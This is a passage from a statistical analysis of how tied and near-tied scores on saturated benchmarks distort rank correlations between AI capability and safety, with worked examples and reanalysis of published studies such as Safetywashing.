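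The cutoff is uncertain as well. If each of twenty models has an even chance of passing, between 6 and 14 will pass in about 96% of samples. With 14 passes instead of 10, the same tau-a of 0.279 gives an r of 0.69.

The errors grow as more models reach the ceiling. When 90% of them do, tau-a goes from −0.19 to 0.19 as r goes from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.05 in tau-a becomes, on average, an error of about 0.26 in r.

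In very small sets, tau-a can fall outside the bridge function's range. When eight of ten models are at the ceiling, the function's maximum is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The ten-model example has a tau-a of 0.38, so the software returns an r at or near its upper limit of 1, even though the hidden order of the top eight models is unknown. Anthropic's election test gives an r of −1 for the same reason.

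## Measuring again with more trials, harder tests or fewer benchmarks

Coefficients, bounds and copulas all start from the scores already recorded. Another view is that no formula can recover an order missing from those scores, so the remedy for ties is better data. A researcher can run the same test more times, write harder questions, or leave saturated benchmarks out of the comparison.

### How often equal models tie

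Suppose two models have the same chance p of passing each of n questions, and all their answers are independent. The chance that they get the same score is

P(tie) = Σ [ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ]² ≈ 1 / ( 2√(π · n · p(1 − p)) )

where k runs from 0 to n. The approximation is good if each model is likely to have at least several passes and several failures. The table gives exact values.

| Questions | Both models pass 50% | Both pass 97% | Both pass 99.9% |
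|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Asking ten times as many questions makes ties about a third as common (√10 ≈ 3.2), except when scores are very close to the ceiling, where the first tenfold increase reduces ties much less. Ties between equal models are harmless in themselves, but models that differ slightly tie about as often.

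Running 300 prompts ten times is as good as running 3,000 different prompts only if every prompt is equally hard. Suppose two models always pass 29 of 30 questions and pass the last one 10% of the time. Their average pass rate is 97%, but their chance of a tie is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, compared with 0.33 if they had a 97% chance of passing each question. Ten runs reduce the chance of a tie to 0.31, but any difference between the models comes from a single question.

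### One run against eighty

In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a ranking from one run matches a ranking from many. They gave 20 reasoning models four mathematics contests of 30 questions each and collected 80 answers per question from every model, 192,000 in all. (Three of the 20 are the same OpenAI model at different effort settings.) They then compared 72 ranking methods. The simplest is average accuracy, and others include voting rules, which treat each question as a voter, and the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from head-to-head wins.

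The reference ranking is by average accuracy over all 80 runs. When the other methods also use all 80 runs, the choice of method makes little difference. Their mean tau-b with the reference is 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the contest, and 19 to 34 methods reproduce the reference exactly. Rankings from a single run match the reference clearly less well, even with the best method for each contest.

| Contest | Average accuracy | Best tau-b from one run |
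|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62% | 0.779 |
| AIME 2025 | 53% | 0.798 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 33% | 0.790 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 59% | 0.858 |
| All four (120 questions) | 52% | 0.865 |

On three of the contests, the best method benefited from a second, "greedy" run, in which a model always picks its most probable next word. Without that run, average accuracy would have reached about 0.76 to 0.81 on the separate contests. Adding the greedy run is risky, because it lowered agreement on HMMT and reduced tau-b from 0.865 to 0.786 when all four contests were pooled.

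The study scores agreement with tau-b, so its results depend on one of the disputed treatments of ties. Twenty models form 190 pairs. With no ties, a tau-b of 0.79 would mean 20 pairs were in the wrong order. If the single run tied 12 pairs and the reference tied none, about 16 wrongly ordered pairs would give the same value. Tau-a would then be 0.76 and gamma 0.82, so the choice of coefficient matters little here, though it would matter much more on a saturated test.

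None of these contests is saturated, so the shortfall comes mostly from chance. Hariri and colleagues also repeated the analysis with random subsets of the models. The average tau-b hardly changed, but it varied much more between small subsets. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation between subsets was 0.21 with five models and 0.06 with fifteen. A researcher who compares only a handful of models can therefore get a much higher or lower tau-b depending on which models they choose.

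More runs make a ranking more repeatable, but not necessarily more correct. On the pooled contests, a voting rule called Nanson's had the highest agreement between its one-run and 80-run rankings, at 0.892, but only 0.807 with the reference. Finer grading had a similar effect. In a test with 11 of the models, the researchers sorted answers into several categories instead of just right and wrong. Of the eight schemes they highlight, one based only on another model's judgement of the answers was the most repeatable and agreed least with the ranking by accuracy. Extra detail can break ties, but it may do so by rewarding something other than accuracy.

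Some ranking methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Hariri and colleagues construct a case with three models and eight questions, in which A answers six correctly, B five and C two. On the questions that only one model in each pair answers correctly, A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 6 to 2, while B beats C by 3 to 0. Average accuracy puts A first, but the Bradley–Terry model puts B, which never lost a question to C, narrowly ahead. Repeating the same results any number of times changes neither ranking, so choosing between them still requires deciding what "better" means.

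### How large a benchmark needs to be

*STRABLE* (2026) derives how the expected tau grows with the size of a benchmark. Its own benchmark, which is unrelated to safety, compares methods for making predictions from 108 data tables that contain both text and numbers. In the basic derivation, a method's score on each table is its true average plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

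Let Δ be the true gap between two methods. After N tables, the observed gap has a mean of Δ and a variance of 2σ²/N. If Δ is positive, the two methods come out in the right order with probability

q = Φ( Δ√N / (σ√2) )

On average, the pair therefore adds 2q − 1 to the numerator of tau. This equals erf(Δ√N / 2σ), where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. Averaging over all pairs gives

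expected tau with the true ranking = mean of erf( |Δ|√N / 2σ )

expected tau between two separate benchmarks of size N = mean of erf²( |Δ|√N / 2σ )

The second expression has a square because both benchmarks have independent errors. Two benchmarks therefore correlate less with each other than either does with the truth, so a low correlation between them may partly reflect noise in both.

Splitting the tables into separate halves of 54 gave a tau of about 0.86 between the two rankings. By extrapolation, two benchmarks of 108 tables each would reach about 0.90, and the full benchmark would have a tau of about 0.93 with the true ranking, though this last figure could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on how close the methods are. When the benchmark is large, the closest pair of methods determines how fast the remaining disagreement shrinks. A pair with no true gap adds zero to tau on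 average, however large the benchmark is.

The same reasoning applies roughly to safety prompts, with the variance of a single pass-or-fail answer in place of σ². In the earlier example, two models fail 0.5% and 0.1% of the time and tie on about 25% of 300-prompt tests. The safer one scores higher on about 68% of tests and lower on 7%, so the pair adds 0.68 − 0.07 = 0.61 to tau on average. The formula gives 0.63, even though it assumes normally distributed scores, which never tie exactly. On 3,000 prompts, the safer model scores higher more than 99% of the time.

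Running more trials can help separate tied models if they sometimes fail. Models that never fail on the test's prompts will get a perfect score on every run and stay tied. Even a model that fails once in a million attempts would need more than 3,000 runs of a 300-prompt test before a failure became likely.

### Harder questions

Harder questions can separate models that longer tests can't. In the question-level model from item response theory, the pass rate p changes with ability at a rate of a · p(1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination. The variance of one answer is p(1 − p). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the information that a question provides about small differences in ability:

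information = a² · p(1 − p)

A question provides the most information when models pass it 50% of the time. A question they pass 97% of the time provides about a ninth as much, and one they pass 99.9% of the time about 1/250 as much. By this measure, 300 prompts with a pass rate of 99.9% provide about as much information as one or two questions with a pass rate of 50%.

This comparison assumes that the hard questions discriminate equally well and, less plausibly, that they measure the same ability. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for questions on a chosen subject, and report that questions on the same subject can rank models very differently. The best models on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism could fall almost to last place on related sentence-completion questions from another benchmark.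 Question format may explain much of the change, since Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

Safety tests are especially prone to this problem. The obvious way to make a refusal test harder is to disguise the harmful requests, for example as fiction or as part of a long technical task. Scores then depend partly on whether a model recognises the disguised requests as harmful. Two models that tied on plain requests may differ in this skill, even if they are equally likely to refuse requests they recognise as harmful. More capable models might recognise more of the disguised requests, which would introduce a correlation with capability that the old test didn't have.

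One way to check a harder test is to compare how it and the old test rank the models that score below the old test's ceiling. If the two orders are much the same, the harder test's ranking of the models tied at the ceiling is more trustworthy. The check fails if the weaker models all score zero on the harder test, because this replaces ties at the top with ties at the bottom.

A replacement test can also saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better and that keeping the test questions private made little difference, but the second finding rests on very little data because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. They also point out that saturation isn't always bad, because saturation on a valid benchmark can mean that models have solved the task. If so, a harder test measures something new rather than correcting the earlier result.

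### Dropping saturated benchmarks

The cheapest option is to leave a saturated benchmark out. Desai and colleagues did this before comparing the rankings of 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They excluded a benchmark if

(top score − median score) / possible score range < 0.05

The rule removed four benchmarks: DecodingTrust Stereotype, CIVICS, BoolQ and IMDB. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and IMDB tests whether a model can classify film reviews as positive or negative.

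With 53 models, the median is the 27th score, so on a test scored from 0 to 100, the rule excludes any benchmark on which at least 27 models are within five points of the best one. It reliably excludes benchmarks with a large tied group at the top. In the ten-model example with eight perfect scores, the median equals the top score, so the gap is zero.

But if 26 of the 53 models score 100% and the 27th scores 90%, the gap is 0.10 and the benchmark stays. Then 325 of the 1,378 pairs are tied, and tau-b cannot exceed 0.87 if no two models tie on capability. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues would detect this saturation because it compares only the top five models.

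The rule also doesn't depend on the number of questions. Desai and colleagues kept a 30-question sample of the mathematics benchmark MATH, on which two versions of Llama 2 tied at 10%. In HELM, an earlier Stanford comparison of many models, they scored 26.1% and 10.7%. HELM used different variants of these models and put worked examples in the prompts, so the short sample may not be the only reason for the tie. The rule would also remove a 10,000-prompt test with scores spread evenly from 96% to 100%, even though the standard error of each score is at most 0.2 points and the test therefore ranks many of the models reliably. In safety work, the difference between failing 4% of the time and almost never failing may be what matters.

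The gap can be small even when scores are low, so the formula also excludes a benchmark if most models cluster around 30%. The result also depends on which models are tested. The set of 53 includes models with as few as half a billion parameters, which help keep the median low. With only the strongest recent models, more benchmarks would probably be excluded.

Some ties come from the answer format, a cause the gap rule cannot detect. Desai and colleagues removed four more benchmarks because the scores depended too much on format. One was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those questions. Correcting the instructions would work better here than any treatment of ties.

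The main objection to exclusion is that it determines which safety properties researchers study. The count of four out of 56 understates this effect, because Desai and colleagues had already stopped collecting data for four other saturated benchmarks and dropped the saturated parts of four more. All eight concern safety or social values. One of them, RealToxicityPrompts, tests whether a model continues a text with toxic language, which none of the seven safety concepts in the main analysis covers. Exclusion is most likely to remove the safety problems that developers have solved, because a benchmark saturates when most models do well on it. The remaining correlations describe the problems on which models still differ. The full correlation matrix includes the four benchmarks that failed the gap rule, so readers can see what excluding them changed, but it omits the four for which data collection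 stopped early.

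## Whether ties make a correlation look weaker or stronger

Ties on a saturated benchmark can make a correlation look weaker or stronger. Quan and colleagues warn that tau-a is likely to underestimate a correlation when many pairs are tied, but the same is not true of every coefficient.

In the ten-model example with five perfect safety scores, tau-b is 0.88, but the hidden tau can be anywhere from 0.56 to 1. It is 1 if the hidden safety order of those five models matches their capability order, which makes tau-b too low, and 0.56 if the order is exactly reversed, which makes tau-b far too high.

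Now suppose that the capability test is saturated as well, and the same five models share the top score on both benchmarks. Each benchmark then has 35 untied pairs, all of them concordant, so

tau-b = 35 / √(35 × 35) = 1

Gamma is also 1, and so is rho, because every model has the same midrank on both benchmarks. But the hidden tau could be 0.56, if the two benchmarks' hidden orders of the top five models are opposite. These three coefficients can't be too low, because 1 is the maximum. Tau-a is 0.78, which could be too high or too low. Capability indices seldom produce ties, so this problem mostly affects researchers who measure capability with a single, nearly saturated test.

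### When coarser scores fit better

Ties on only one benchmark can also raise a coefficient. In the earlier set of ten models, capability and safety are unrelated among the five below the ceiling. If they are also unrelated among the top five, the hidden safety ranks, from least to most capable, could be 3, 4, 1, 5, 2 for the bottom five and 8, 9, 6, 10, 7 for the top five.

| What the safety benchmark records | tau-a | tau-b | gamma | rho |
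|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten ranks | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| A shared top score for the safest five | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Pass for the safest five, fail for the rest | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.87 |

Each half contains five concordant and five discordant pairs, which cancel in the numerator. Tying these pairs therefore leaves P − Q unchanged but shrinks the denominators of tau-b and gamma, so the correlation looks stronger even though the benchmark records less information.

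Neuroscientists have met this problem when testing theories of how the brain represents images. A theory predicts how different the brain's responses to each pair of images should be, and researchers correlate these predictions with measurements. A crude theory may predict only that animals and objects produce different responses, which leaves many predictions tied. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, found that rho and tau-b score such theories too highly, and that tau-a is more likely to rank the true theory above a simplified one. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* also favors tau-a, or a version of rho based on random tie-breaking.

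Tau-a works well for judging theories, because a theory that leaves pairs tied should lose credit for them. It is a worse choice for comparing how closely safety benchmarks follow capability, because it makes easy benchmarks look even less related to capability than tau-b does.

### The attenuation rule

For rho, there is a condition under which ties always weaken the correlation, and by a known factor. Let a be a model's capability rank, B its hidden safety rank, b its recorded safety midrank and m the average rank. Suppose there are no ties on capability, and that the expected capability rank is a linear function of the hidden safety rank:

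expected a = m + h(B − m)

The slope h is the hidden rho, because a and B both take the values 1 to n and so have the same spread.

A tied group occupies consecutive places in the hidden order, and its midrank b is the average of its hidden ranks. Averaging the equation over the group gives an expected capability rank of m + h(b − m), so the group lies on the same line as the individual models. The expected sum of cross-products is therefore h · Σ(b − m)², and dividing by the usual denominator gives

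expected rho = h · Σ(b − m)² / √( Σ(a − m)² · Σ(b − m)² ) = h · √( Σ(b − m)² / Σ(a − m)² )

The last square root is the attainable maximum of rho, so the recorded rho equals, on average, the hidden rho times this maximum. Midranks reduce the spread of the safety ranks but don't change the slope. In large sets, the variance of the midranks shrinks by a fraction equal to the probability that three randomly chosen models all tie, according to a lemma by Pohle and colleagues. If 80% of models are at the ceiling, that probability is 0.8³ = 0.51, and rho falls to 70% of its hidden value.

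The best argument for the rescaled rho is that dividing by the maximum rho possible with the ties reverses the weakening they cause. But this assumes that the relation between capability and safety stays the same among the models tied at the ceiling, where nobody can check it. Suppose five of ten models tie at the ceiling on one score, and without the ceiling their order would be the reverse of their order on the other score. If the remaining five rank the same on both scores, the recorded rho is 0.94 and rescaling raises it to 1, although rho without the ceiling would be 0.76. A different relation among the best models is therefore the most serious threat to the rule that ties make a correlation look weaker.

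The rule also fails when capability scores tie, as in the example with five models tied on both benchmarks. A curved relation below or above the ceiling also causes errors, though these can be small.

### The coefficients under a normal model

Kendall's coefficients have no equally simple rule, so comparing them requires a specific model of the hidden scores. The values below assume the latent normal model, a large set of AI models, and a hidden normal correlation r of 0.6, which gives a hidden tau of 0.41 and a hidden rho of 0.58.

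| Recorded scores | tau-a | tau-b | gamma | rho | rho divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Safety: half the models at the ceiling, the rest ranked | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Safety: 80% at the ceiling, the rest ranked | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Safety: half pass, half fail | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Safety and capability: half pass, half fail on each | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

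Readers can check the last two rows by hand. When only safety is pass or fail, tau-a is 0.279, as in the earlier worked example, and half of all pairs are tied on safety. Tau-b is then 0.279/√0.5 = 0.39, and gamma is 0.279/0.5 = 0.56. Models that pass are on average at the 64th percentile of capability, and models that fail are on average at the 36th. Rho is half of that gap (0.139) divided by the standard deviation of a percentile rank (1/√12 = 0.289), which is 0.48.

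Dividing the expected tau-a by a fixed number in this way only approximates the expected tau-b, because tau-b's denominator varies from sample to sample. Quan and colleagues checked the approximation for 84 observations with an even split and found it almost indistinguishable from simulated averages.

When both benchmarks are pass or fail, the arcsine formula for normal quadrants gives a model a probability of 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π) = 0.352 of passing both, and the same probability of failing both. The two mixed results have a probability of 0.148 each. A pair is concordant if one model passes both tests and the other fails both, so

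concordant share = 2 × 0.352² = 0.248

discordant share = 2 × 0.148² = 0.044

Tau-a is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs, which is 0.205. Half the pairs are tied on each benchmark, so tau-b is 0.205/0.5 = 0.41. Rho is also 0.41, because it always equals tau-b when both variables take only two values. Gamma counts only the pairs that are tied on neither benchmark, which are 0.292 of the total, so it is 0.205/0.292 = 0.70.

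Tau-b matches the hidden tau in the last row because, when both variables are split at the median, tau-b equals (2/π) · arcsin(r), which is the hidden tau. Barbiero and Hitaj (2020), in *Goodman and Kruskal’s Gamma Coefficient for Ordinalized Bivariate Normal Distributions*, derive the corresponding result for gamma, 2 · tau / (1 + tau²), where tau is the hidden value. This gamma is never closer to zero than the hidden tau.

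Tau-b is less accurate when the splits are uneven. Agresti (1976), in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, divided two normal variables into categories in 226 ways, with two to ten categories each. When r is 0.5, the tau between the undivided variables is 0.333 and the rho is 0.483.

| Coefficient | Hidden value | Average over the 226 grids | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
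| tau-b | 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.05 |
| gamma | 0.333 | 0.573 | 0.25 |
| midrank rho | 0.483 | 0.351 | 0.15 |

Agresti recommends tau-b on this evidence, but warns that it can be much too low when more than 85% of pairs are tied on at least one variable. The worst grids combine a very easy test with a very hard one. If 90% of models pass the safety test, only 10% pass the capability test, and the hidden tau is 0.333, then tau-b is 0.10 and gamma is 0.85. A researcher could therefore report almost no link or a very strong one, depending on which coefficient they used.

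Gamma's inflation shrinks slowly as the number of categories grows. For a hidden tau of 0.4 and equally likely categories, Barbiero and Hitaj obtain a gamma of 0.69 with two categories, 0.54 with five, 0.44 with twenty and 0.41 with a hundred. With five categories, gamma is slightly larger (0.56) if the higher categories are more likely. Midrank rho is too low with few categories and rises towards its hidden value as categories are added. *smartcor* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with r at 0.8, midrank rho is below r by about 0.11 with three categories and 0.03 with nine.

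Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show that ties inflate gamma, without assuming a normal distribution. In their invented data, a student rates the chance of remembering each of 50 word pairs and then takes a memory test. Sorting the ratings into ten, five and two bins gives gammas of 0.904, 0.915 and 0.932. From the same counts, tau-b is 0.65, 0.67 and 0.67, while tau-a falls from 0.43 to 0.33.

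Agresti's evidence for tau-b is strong as long as the hidden relation is roughly normal. None of the 226 grids covers the case where capability and safety are related differently among the best models, and that difference could mislead a reader of saturated benchmarks.

### Near-ties ordered by noise

Models near a ceiling often have slightly different scores because of luck. Midranks and gamma adjust only for exact ties, not for these near-ties.

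Suppose the top eight of our ten models score between 99% and 100%, and chance alone determines their order. This is the same as breaking an eight-way tie at random. Because there are no exact ties, tau-a, tau-b and gamma are equal and average 0.38, while rho averages 0.49. If the developer rounds the eight scores to 100%, tau-b rises to 0.61, rho to 0.70 and gamma to 1. Reporting scores to more decimal places can therefore weaken a correlation considerably.

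*Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) gives a formula for how well a noisy ranking matches the true one when true scores and errors are both normal. Converted from the share of correctly ordered pairs to tau, it is

expected tau with the true order = (2/π) · arctan( spread of true scores / spread of errors )

When the measurement error and the models' true pass rates have the same standard deviation, the recorded order has a tau of 0.5 with the true order. For models that pass about 99.5% of 300 prompts, the error has a standard deviation of roughly 0.41 percentage points. If their true pass rates have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, tau falls to about 0.15.

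A single near-tie has little effect on rho in a large set. *Transformation of Mean Opinion Scores* (2020) studies speech-quality tests, where listeners' average ratings are often too close to separate, and calculates how much rho changes when two items that should tie get consecutive ranks instead. The change can exceed 0.05 with ten items but is at most about 0.002 with fifty, the average size of the study's 18 datasets. However, a saturated benchmark may have dozens of near-tied pairs.

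Noise usually weakens a correlation. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler prove in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations* (2018) that noise pulls tau towards zero without changing its sign if the errors are independent of the true scores and of each other, and if the two true scores rise or fall together in a sufficiently regular way. They found no equally simple conditions for rho. In their simulations with r at 0.5, rho was about a third too low when each variable's errors had half the variance of its true scores.

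Errors that two benchmarks share can instead make a correlation look stronger. For example, a faulty answer parser might lower a model's score on both its mathematics test and its safety test. If the true scores are unrelated, and the errors have half the variance of the true scores and a correlation of 0.5 across the two benchmarks, the recorded scores have an r of 0.17 and a tau of 0.11. Rescaling for ties would enlarge this false correlation.

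### Which way each coefficient errs

For exact ties on safety alone, we can work out what each coefficient assumes about the tied models. As before, t is the hidden tau among the tied pairs. Let M be the attainable maximum of tau-b. The share of untied pairs is M², so

hidden tau = M² · gamma + (1 − M²) · t

As we have seen, tau-a is correct when t = 0, and gamma when t equals gamma. Since tau-b is M · gamma, setting it equal to the hidden tau and solving for t gives

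t = gamma · M / (1 + M)

Ties make M less than 1, so tau-b is correct when the correlation among the tied pairs is slightly less than half of gamma, or an even smaller fraction of gamma if most pairs are tied.

| Coefficient | Value of t at which it is correct | Five of ten models tied | Eight of ten models tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tau-b | gamma · M / (1 + M) | 0.47 | 0.38 |
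| gamma | gamma | 1 | 1 |

Whatever the sign of gamma, a coefficient is below the hidden tau if the real t is above the value listed for that coefficient in the table, and above the hidden tau if t is below that value. The same algebra applies to rho if the rescaled rho replaces gamma, the maximum of rho replaces M, and the slope of capability rank on hidden safety rank within the tied group replaces t.

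In the normal model with r at 0.6 and half the models at the ceiling, t is 0.26. Tau-b would be correct if t were 0.21, so it is only slightly too low. With 80% at the ceiling, the tied models cover most of the range of hidden safety, so t rises to 0.33. Tau-b would still be correct only if t were 0.21, so it is now clearly too low. Gamma would be correct if t were 0.46 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so it is too high in both.

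Tau-a is too low if safety continues to rise with capability above the ceiling. Gamma is too high if the link is weaker among the tied models than in the other pairs, which is likely when the tied models resemble each other. Tau-b is usually closest, but it becomes too low when most models have perfect scores. When both benchmarks tie the same models, tau-b moves towards gamma and can also be too high. If safety falls with capability among the tied models while the untied pairs show a positive link, all three coefficients are too high.

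## What ties do to published links between capability and safety

Ties can badly distort a capabilities correlation, but only when a large share of the models have the same score. Studies hardly ever report how many models tied, so we usually can't tell directly whether ties distorted a published result. We can still calculate how many ties it would take to overturn the result and judge whether that many are plausible.

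Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced the capabilities correlation in *Safetywashing*. They tested 26 open-weight chat models, with half a billion to 180 billion parameters, on 12 capability benchmarks. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is a model's capabilities score, and it accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. They then computed Spearman's rho between this score and each safety score, with higher safety scores meaning safer models. No two models have the same capabilities score, even when rounded to two decimals, so all the ties are in the safety scores and the simple formulas for the attainable maximum apply.

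Later studies applied the idea to other questions. Desai and colleagues asked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank 53 models similarly. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. Epoch AI publishes a matrix of rank correlations among capability benchmarks, which helps readers judge what counts as a high correlation.

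| Study | Models | Coefficient | Information about ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | rho | no counts; one benchmark described as saturated |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | rho | no counts; saturated benchmarks excluded |
| Wang and colleagues | up to 22, later 41 | rho, and partial rho from midranks | 11 of 22 models at the ceiling on one measure |
| Epoch AI | at least 5 shared by each pair of benchmarks | rho | no counts |

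Only Wang and colleagues mention midranks. The others just name Spearman's correlation, so a reader has to assume their software used the usual version. Hariri and colleagues explain that they chose tau-b because ties are common in their data.

Some researchers use Pearson correlation, which doesn't use ranks and so needs no rule for ties. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on a leaderboard of human votes, and concludes that capability is largely decoupled from safety. But like rank correlation, Pearson correlation can't recover differences between models that all reach a test's maximum score.

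### High correlations leave little room for ties

Ren and colleagues write rho as a percentage and give some values for comparison. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The 12 capability benchmarks have a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark with a similar value is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark, and anything below 40% counts as low.

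Epoch AI's figure for capability benchmarks, 0.73, is close to theirs. (Epoch AI calls this the median for 17 benchmarks in one passage and the average for 15 in another.) It chose Spearman's coefficient because progress and saturation make the relation between two benchmarks nonlinear. Using ranks solves that problem, but switching from Pearson to Spearman doesn't help when scores tie or noise decides their order.

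Some of Epoch AI's pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models. If four of the five tied on one benchmark, rho could not exceed 0.71. Even without ties, swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical orders of five models lowers rho from 1 to 0.90. Epoch AI is more concerned about the range of models. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. A wide range also makes ties at the ceiling less common, because the weak models rarely score that high.

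The attenuation rule gives an estimate of how many ties would make an ordinary capability benchmark look like a low-correlation safety benchmark. Under this rule, the recorded rho is on average the hidden rho times the maximum rho attainable with those ties.

| Models tied at the ceiling (of 26) | Maximum rho | Recorded value if the hidden rho is 67.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.94 | 63% |
| 18 | 0.82 | 55% |
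| 21 | 0.69 | 46% |
| 22 | 0.63 | 42% |
| 23 | 0.56 | 37% |

It would take 23 of the 26 models, which is a lot for a set that includes many small models from 2023 and early 2024.

A reported rho also limits how many models can have tied. If a study reports a rho of 0.82, the attainable maximum must have been at least 0.82, and too many ties would have made it lower. This limit follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the attenuation rule. The next table applies it to some of the published values for chat models.

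| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation | Largest possible tied group (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 17 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 18 |
| MoralChoice | moral decisions | 46.7% | 23 |
| Discrim-Eval | bias between groups of people | 33.2% | 25 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | refusing harmful requests | −18.2% | 25 |
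| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% | 23 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | 21 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | 16 |

The strong correlations limit how many models could have been tied. On ETHICS, for example, at least nine models must have had a score other than the most common one. If there were ties, the attenuation rule implies that the hidden correlation is higher than the published 82.2%. The paper's best-known claim, that about half of the safety benchmarks closely follow capability, is therefore fairly secure. The strong negative results are too, because under the rule ties move a correlation towards zero without changing its sign. Ties therefore could not have produced the finding that sycophancy gets worse as models improve.

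Ties could have affected the low correlations more, because a rho of 33% is compatible with almost any number of ties. If 18 models had tied on Discrim-Eval, dividing by the maximum rho those ties allow would raise its value to 41%, just over the threshold. Ren and colleagues don't report how many models tied on Discrim-Eval, but they do say that MoralChoice was saturated, with most models at around 100%. If 21 models had exactly the same top score, its 46.7% would correspond to a hidden correlation of 68%, which is typical of a capability benchmark. But "around 100%" may mean near-ties rather than exact ones, in which case the correction would not account for them.

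Published safety scores can be this crowded. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models (87%) score above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, almost the same share as 23 out of 26. Rounding those 67 scores to the same value would reduce a hidden correlation of 67.5% to 39%. If the scores stayed distinct but their order was random, the correlation would fall to 23%.

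The same paper argues that item response theory can separate these models, because their estimated abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. But such scales magnify tiny differences between scores near the maximum. Across the benchmarks, the estimates also rank the models almost exactly as the plain scores do (a rho of 0.97 to 1.00).

On HarmBench, only 19 of the 77 models score above 0.95, and none do on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or the biosecurity part of WMDP. Treating those 19 as tied would lower a correlation of 67.5% by only half a percentage point. Whether ties matter therefore depends on the benchmark.

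For plain harmful requests, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −65.5% among 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants, but only −18.2% among 26 chat models. The weaker correlation is better explained by developers training some chat models to refuse much more than others, whatever their capability, than by ties near the ceiling. Chat models could tie there because they refuse plain requests, but even if 25 of the 26 tied exactly, the rule would leave a correlation of −22%. Near-ties ordered by luck could weaken it to −18.2% if they involved 23 or 24 models, but in the later study's HarmBench figures, only a quarter of the 77 models are that close to the top.

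Ren and colleagues also report the slope, which is how much a safety score changes as capability rises. On MACHIAVELLI, the correlation is −49.9%, but the scores hardly differ between models. Rho can't show this because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A nearly flat slope is a sign that the ranking may depend on very small differences, and researchers can report it without counting ties.

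### Can ceilings explain why safety benchmarks disagree?

Desai and colleagues grouped their benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and averaged the rank correlations within each concept. After exclusions, 48 benchmarks remained. Capability benchmarks for the same concept correlate fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often don't, and many correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias are near or below zero. The average within-concept correlation is 0.29 lower for safety than for capability.

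A smaller study, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It reports low agreement among four benchmarks' rankings of 12 models. It also found that 24 of 40 core benchmarks for agents measure only safety, not whether the model is still useful. A model can get the maximum score on such a benchmark by refusing everything, and so tie with models that refuse only what they should.

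Ties at the ceiling can't fully explain the weak agreement, even though safety benchmarks saturate easily. Under the exclusion rule that Desai and colleagues applied, at most 26 of the 53 models can tie at the top of a benchmark. With 26 tied, the maximum rho is 0.94. If both benchmarks in a pair have that many ties, the two factors roughly multiply, giving 0.88. (This is only a guide, because rho can also rise when the same models tie on both.) Ties at the ceiling would therefore lower a correlation by at most about 0.12, and by less if the hidden correlation were below 1, whereas the gap is 0.29.

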